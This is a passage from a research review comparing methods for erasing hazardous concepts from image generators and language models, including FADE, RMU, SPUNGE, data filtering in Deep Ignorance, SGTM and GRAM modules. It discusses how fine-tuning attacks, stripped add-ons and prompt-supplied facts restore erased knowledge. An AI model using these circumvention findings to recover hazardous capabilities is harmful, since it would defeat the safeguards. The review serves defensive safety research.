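These low scores also depend on a demanding test. Kil and colleagues used the 60 prompts with the highest toxicity scores in each category and counted irrelevant pictures as failures. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 8.5 per cent of RECE's I2P pictures and 8.8 per cent of SAFREE's were flagged as inappropriate. But its detector, Q16, checks only whether a picture is inappropriate, so a picture that has lost its subject can still pass.

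### Is the growing cost unavoidable?

The κ bound from Wang and colleagues implies that an edit must disturb harmless prompts whose activations lie in the target's region. FADE and EBSG don't avoid this, because a router or detector that reacts to the target will often react to a harmless prompt in the same region. But if most harmless prompts trigger no correction, the damage to more distant concepts need not grow much with each added risk. FADE is better evidence for this than EBSG, because Kil and colleagues used only harmful prompts in their test of seven categories.

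Conditional correction produces more false alarms as the number of concepts grows. If each of seven detectors falsely flagged 1 per cent of harmless prompts, independently of the others, about 7 per cent of harmless prompts would trigger at least one. With thirty detectors, it would be 26 per cent. FADE's router relies on the best match between individual words, so a prompt for an English garden may activate the add-on for the English springer, a breed of dog. The add-on may do little harm there because it is trained to leave other prompts alone, but the chance of an unwanted change still rises with each added concept.

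A published model would also lose much of this protection if a user removed the router and add-ons. Li, Deng and colleagues note that their formula-based edit alone leaves the targets largely visible. Erasure built fully into one set of weights is harder to remove, but CeFlune's weaker erasure of nudity and the failure of FADE's shared add-on suggest that it is also harder to extend to many targets. These results come from particular training methods, so they don't prove that every combined edit must involve losses as large.

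### Several kinds of hazardous knowledge

For language models, the natural test would erase biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from one model and compare it with three models that each lost one field. The WMDP researchers erased biology and cybersecurity together, but not chemistry, and the model's MMLU score fell by 1.5 points. Dividing that drop between the two fields would require models that lost only one. If erasing either field alone lowered the score by 0.75 points, the losses would simply add up, but if either alone lowered it by 1.4 points, erasing the second would lower it by only another 0.1.

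If erasing a second field takes away little more of a model's general ability, the method may be suppressing knowledge rather than removing it. To cover another subject, a model edited with RMU mainly has to learn to recognise it, and can then reuse the disruption it already has. Actual removal allows no such reuse, because deleting facts about viruses deletes nothing about software flaws.

Similarly, FADE's 16 add-ons all share a component that accounts for about 78 per cent of the total size of their changes, measured by squared length, although their targets range from churches to nudity. Much of what each add-on learned therefore seems to be a general way to suppress a concept.

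A relearning test could check for this in a language model. After a joint erasure, a tester would retrain the model on biology alone and then ask it about cybersecurity. If it could answer again, the two erasures probably relied on a shared mechanism, so undoing one would also undo the other. Separate erasures in three models would not fail together in this way.

SPUNGE ("split, unlearn, merge") splits the forget set by an attribute such as scientific field, uses an existing method to erase each part from a separate copy of the model, and then merges the copies. Each copy has to lose only one kind of material, so the erasures don't compete during training.

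The conflict can still appear when the developer merges the copies. Averaging them dilutes each copy's change to the weights, as it does with add-ons for image generators. With seven risks, each change would shrink to a seventh of its size. Adding the changes at full strength avoids this, but it also adds all their side effects, and changes that push the same weight in opposite directions still cancel. More selective merging methods can reduce these conflicts. The developer would still have to repeat the recovery tests on the merged model, because good results for the separate copies would not guarantee that the erasures had survived the merge.

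### Can celebrities and garbage trucks stand in for risks?

The tests that erased the most concepts at once used celebrities, artists and objects. MACE can erase up to 100 concepts, and FADE erased 30 celebrities. The joint tests of CeFlune and FADE each included only one risk category, nudity. Celebrities are convenient to test because each has a name and a fairly stable appearance and can be detected automatically. Erasing many of them is a good test of whether edits to the same weights interfere with each other, but it probably makes joint erasure look easier than it is for risks.

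Cai and colleagues argue that existing methods work well on narrow concepts such as Pikachu or Elon Musk but much less well on broad ones such as violence. In their examples, SAFREE and another recent method, TRCE, suppress bloodshed but still allow gunfights and riots. They therefore represent each category by several prototypes, found by clustering the differences between pictures with and without the concept. Their own method also works better on some categories than others. It reduced the share of flagged pictures from 54.5 to 1.7 per cent for sexual content, but only from 42.1 to 10.1 per cent for shocking content.

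The number of erased concepts is also a misleading measure of the damage, because a broad concept can involve several directions. The surgeon example assumed one direction for each of the seven risks. If each risk needed five, all at right angles, an edit would have to remove 35. A harmless vector with a cosine of only 0.1 to each would keep 81 per cent of its length, compared with 96 per cent after the removal of seven directions. Erasing thirty celebrities might do less damage than this because human faces share many features, so the directions to remove overlap, whereas nudity and hate symbols have much less in common.

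The results for nudity partly fit this concern. In FADE's main model, erasure reduced object recognition by 94 per cent but the share of frames flagged for nudity by only 77 per cent. The two figures come from different detectors, so they are only roughly comparable. In CeFlune's joint test, the erasure rate fell most for nudity, by 29 points. It also fell by 21 points for churches, a much narrower concept, so a concept's breadth can't be the only reason its erasure weakens.

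The harmless images at risk also differ. A celebrity test usually checks whether the model can still generate other famous faces, but erasing nudity, violence and hate can damage images of swimwear and surgery, war photographs, and pictures of museum displays about persecution. A direct test would erase all three risks from one copy of a model and each risk alone from a separate copy, using the same method and the same amount of training per risk. It would then compare how well each risk was erased and the quality of the harmless images.

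## Does removal work better when it is planned during training?

Attempts to erase hazardous knowledge from a finished language model usually only hide it, and brief retraining brings most of it back. A developer who plans ahead can instead leave the hazardous text out of the training data, or have the model learn it in a separate set of weights that can be deleted later. Both options require training from scratch, so researchers can also train a reference model that never sees the hazardous text. Most tests of erasure lack such a model.

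### Leaving the hazardous text out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered biology relevant to weapons out of the training data for language models with 6.9 billion weights. Another language model first listed key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. A simple text search then found the training documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the total, and these were kept. A small classifier checked the rest for hazardous content. A leaflet about covering coughs, for example, might mention enough pathogens to reach the classifier, which should let it through. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

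The researchers compared two filters. The stronger one skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the key terms flagged, removing about 8 per cent of documents from the main training phase and 9 per cent from a shorter final phase. The weaker one used the classifier in the final phase only, where it removed 5 per cent. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so training on filtered data repeated a little of the remaining text.

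Neither filter noticeably reduced general ability, as measured by MMLU's non-biology subjects and three other tests. On WMDP's biology questions, the filtered models scored at chance level when they had to complete an answer instead of choosing a letter. Shone and Dunlap found that the lettered test can miss surviving knowledge, so this result is more convincing than a low score on that test. On multiple-choice questions, filtering worked less well than Circuit Breakers, which disrupts a finished model's activations.

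### Retraining a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP biology documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this better than those protected with Circuit Breakers. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps, so the researchers claim more than a tenfold improvement. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, as one would expect if those models had no hidden knowledge.

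The tests stopped at 300 million tokens, only about 0.05 per cent of the text in the original training, so they did not establish a breaking point. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think high-quality hazardous text will be harder to obtain, since producing WMDP's documents and questions cost over $200,000. The filter also suited this test unusually well, because its key terms came from the same documents that the researchers used for the attack.

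A filtered model can still use hazardous material that someone puts in its prompt. To test this, the researchers used a language model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract. Filtering therefore offers little protection when the model can search online and the hazardous information is easy to find there.

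Filtering also seems to suit precise knowledge better than general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned another team's models, which had been trained on text filtered for toxic content, and found that they did not consistently resist the fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that a model learns a scientific fact from a small set of documents but can be toxic without any precise knowledge. Nudity and violence in an image generator may be closer to toxicity in this respect. CommonCanvas, for example, can still draw Mickey Mouse despite such filtering.

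### Confining hazardous text to weights that can be deleted

No filter separates hazardous text from harmless text perfectly. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous. A looser filter would keep more harmless text but miss more hazardous text. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), trains the model on all the text and controls which weights the text updates.

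In their main experiment, SGTM reserves one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. What happens during training depends on the label:

- On text labelled as biology, the whole model predicts the next token, but only the reserved weights learn. The algorithm calculates the gradient for every weight, then sets it to zero for all the others.
- On text labelled as harmless, the algorithm switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
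- On unlabelled text, all the weights take part and learn as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Most of the biology that the model learned from unlabelled text tends to end up in these weights, so zeroing them removes it. Any that spread to the other weights would survive.

A small example shows why. Suppose a model predicts a number by adding r, from its general weights, to f, from its reserved weights. The right answer is 10. Training minimises

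(10 − r − f)²

and the gradient for the general weights is proportional to the remaining error, 10 − r − f. If r and f both start at 0, an unlabelled example pushes the general weights with a strength of 10. But if labelled examples have already raised f to 9, the remaining error is 1 and the push is only a tenth as strong. The general weights learn little because the reserved weights already do most of the work.

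Researchers call this effect absorption. Shilov and colleagues looked for it in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. Without any masking, Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than English did. The general weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, so gradient size alone doesn't explain why so little knowledge of Spanish ended up in them, and the direction of the updates probably matters too.

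The researchers also measured leakage by leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they trained the model and deleted the reserved weights, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model could have learned from all of it. The leaked share fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but even the largest is very small by current standards.

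### The sevenfold rise in retraining

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed biology. They compared SGTM with a narrow filter, which drops biology articles, and a broad one, which also drops medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows the loss of ability as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38 per cent means ordinary training could reach the same performance with 38 per cent less computation. The last column shows how much biology text was needed in fine-tuning to bring a model's performance on biology back to that of a model trained on everything.

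| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on general subjects | Biology tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Broad filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |
| RMU | – | – | – | 13 million |

The reported sevenfold improvement is SGTM's advantage over RMU, which is known to be easy to reverse. The comparison with filtering is therefore more informative, and SGTM does about as well as filtering, which means never training on biology. Recovering the knowledge took about two thirds as much biology text as the whole training collection contained, so the model seems to have been relearning the subject rather than uncovering knowledge it still had.

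This is good evidence of removal, with two qualifications. When Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with filtered models of equal general ability, SGTM's knowledge of biology at first recovered faster than the narrowly filtered model's, so SGTM may have removed some of it only superficially. The model had also learned little biology even before the reserved weights were deleted, when its penalty on biology was already 85 per cent. Looser masking reduced this to 30 per cent, but the penalty after deletion was then 88 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for filtering.

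The narrow filter also looks better than SGTM in this experiment. It removed nearly as much biology knowledge with far less harm to related subjects, and the model trained on the filtered data improved in general performance because other text replaced the biology. The case for SGTM is that filters miss some documents, and Shilov and colleagues argue that a much larger model could learn a dangerous skill from just a few of them. Their models were too small to test this. The study also measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they could answer hazardous questions.

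### One removable module for each risk

A filtered model has one fixed set of abilities, and a developer who wants to give virologists a different version has to train another model. GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic, produces many versions from one training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add extra neurons to every layer and group them into modules, one per risk. With four risks, the output of each layer's neurons is

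E₀(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h)

where h is the layer's input, E₀ is the general part, and E₁ to E₄ are the modules. Each m is 1 if the developer keeps that module and 0 if not. Four such choices give 2⁴, or 16, configurations.

During training, virology text activates the general weights and the virology module, and the module always learns from it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen during this step, but in the experiments on real text, training still updated them on about half of the batches from the risk categories. The researchers compromised because, in tests on children's stories, freezing the general weights every time isolated each topic best but made the model worse at both general text and the topics it was supposed to keep.

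Roland and colleagues measure a model's performance by its compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same performance. A ratio of 1 means no loss. In one experiment, they trained small models on stories with four removable topics, such as alien encounters. They compared GRAM with filtering and with MaxEnt, an erasure method that makes a finished model's predictions on the target text as uncertain as possible.

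| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Filtering alien stories out of the training data still leaves a score of 0.78, because the model can predict much of an alien story from what it learned about stories in general. GRAM matches filtering before and after retraining, while retraining almost completely undoes MaxEnt's erasure.

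The pattern was similar in models with 800 million weights, trained on web pages, code and scientific papers. Their four modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, which required a separate training run for each of the five versions tested. However, the retraining test used only about half a million tokens per subject, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect that a larger retraining attack would partly restore the knowledge, even in filtered models.

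The researchers also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM performed close to filtering at every size, and the gap between a model without virology and one trained on everything widened as models grew. Resistance to retraining also increased, but the attack became relatively weaker, because its half million tokens equalled about a fifth of the virology text used to train the smallest model and only 0.2 per cent of that used for the largest. The scores are also relative, and the researchers caution in their blog post that larger models remain better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A large GRAM model without its virology module may therefore do better at virology than a small model trained on everything.

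### Removing several modules

Edits to a finished model tend to do more damage as a developer erases more risks. GRAM avoids much of this damage by training the general part of the model to work with or without the modules. On some batches of general text, training switches on a random module, so the general part learns not to depend on which modules are present.

In the story experiments, general performance was about 0.93 whether the researchers deleted all four modules or left one in place. This result depended on how often training switched on a random module. When training never did this, the score was 0.98 with all four modules deleted but 0.87 with one active. When training did it on every batch, deleting all four reduced the score to 0.79, because the general part had come to rely on them.

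General performance also stayed at about 0.88 as the number of removable topics rose from 4 to 20, so adding topics did little harm. But that is still equivalent to losing 12 per cent of the training, and the topics became slightly harder to remove as their number grew. These are story topics, which may overlap less than biology and chemistry do. Anthropic reports that, on real text, deleting modules did not reduce general performance.

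The modules also work well together when a developer keeps them. A model with all four active did as well on virology as one with only the virology module. The main experiments on real text cover six of the sixteen configurations: no modules, each module alone, and all four together.

Unlike FADE's add-ons, which suppress a concept, GRAM's modules hold the knowledge itself, so a developer can publish the weights without them.

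### Missing labels and other languages

All three methods need labels that identify the hazardous text. To test GRAM with incomplete labels, Roland and colleagues removed half of them and let every module learn from the unlabelled text. After they deleted all the modules, the model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for a model trained with a filter that treated unlabelled text as harmless. General performance was 0.96 with GRAM and 0.99 with the filter. Absorption probably explains why GRAM removed more of the hazardous knowledge, though the researchers had to make the modules much smaller to get good results.

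None of the main experiments in these three studies tested hazardous text in a language that the labels didn't cover. The Spanish experiment with SGTM targeted the language itself, not particular content. The English and Spanish stories had the same content, which the model was meant to keep in English.

A filter based on English key terms would probably miss most Chinese papers on dangerous viruses. The model would then learn from them, and because models seem to store facts in a form shared across languages, it might also give the answers in English. Absorption could help SGTM and GRAM if the virology weights respond to the meaning of a text rather than to English words. The experiment with missing labels can't settle this, because the researchers removed labels at random, so every kind of text still had labelled examples. If the labels covered only English, there would be no labelled examples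 in Chinese. Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as an open question.

A direct test would be to train a model on hazardous text in two languages, label the text in only one of them, delete the module, and then ask the model questions in both. The right comparison would be a model that never saw the text in either language.

### What these methods require

A developer has to use these methods during pre-training, so they can't help someone who only has a finished model. The developer also has to choose the risks in advance. If someone discovers a new danger after release, removing it the same way would mean training again, whereas UCE can edit a finished image generator in seconds.

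Deletion also can't separate a hazardous ability from general knowledge if the two depend on the same facts. Anthropic describes this as an open problem for both filtering and GRAM. A user could supply the missing facts in a prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable to this as filtering.

GRAM is in some respects the furthest from practical use. Its tests measure how well models predict text, and nobody yet knows how the modules would interact with the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Anthropic calls the results preliminary, has not applied GRAM to any of its production models, and is not sure it ever will.
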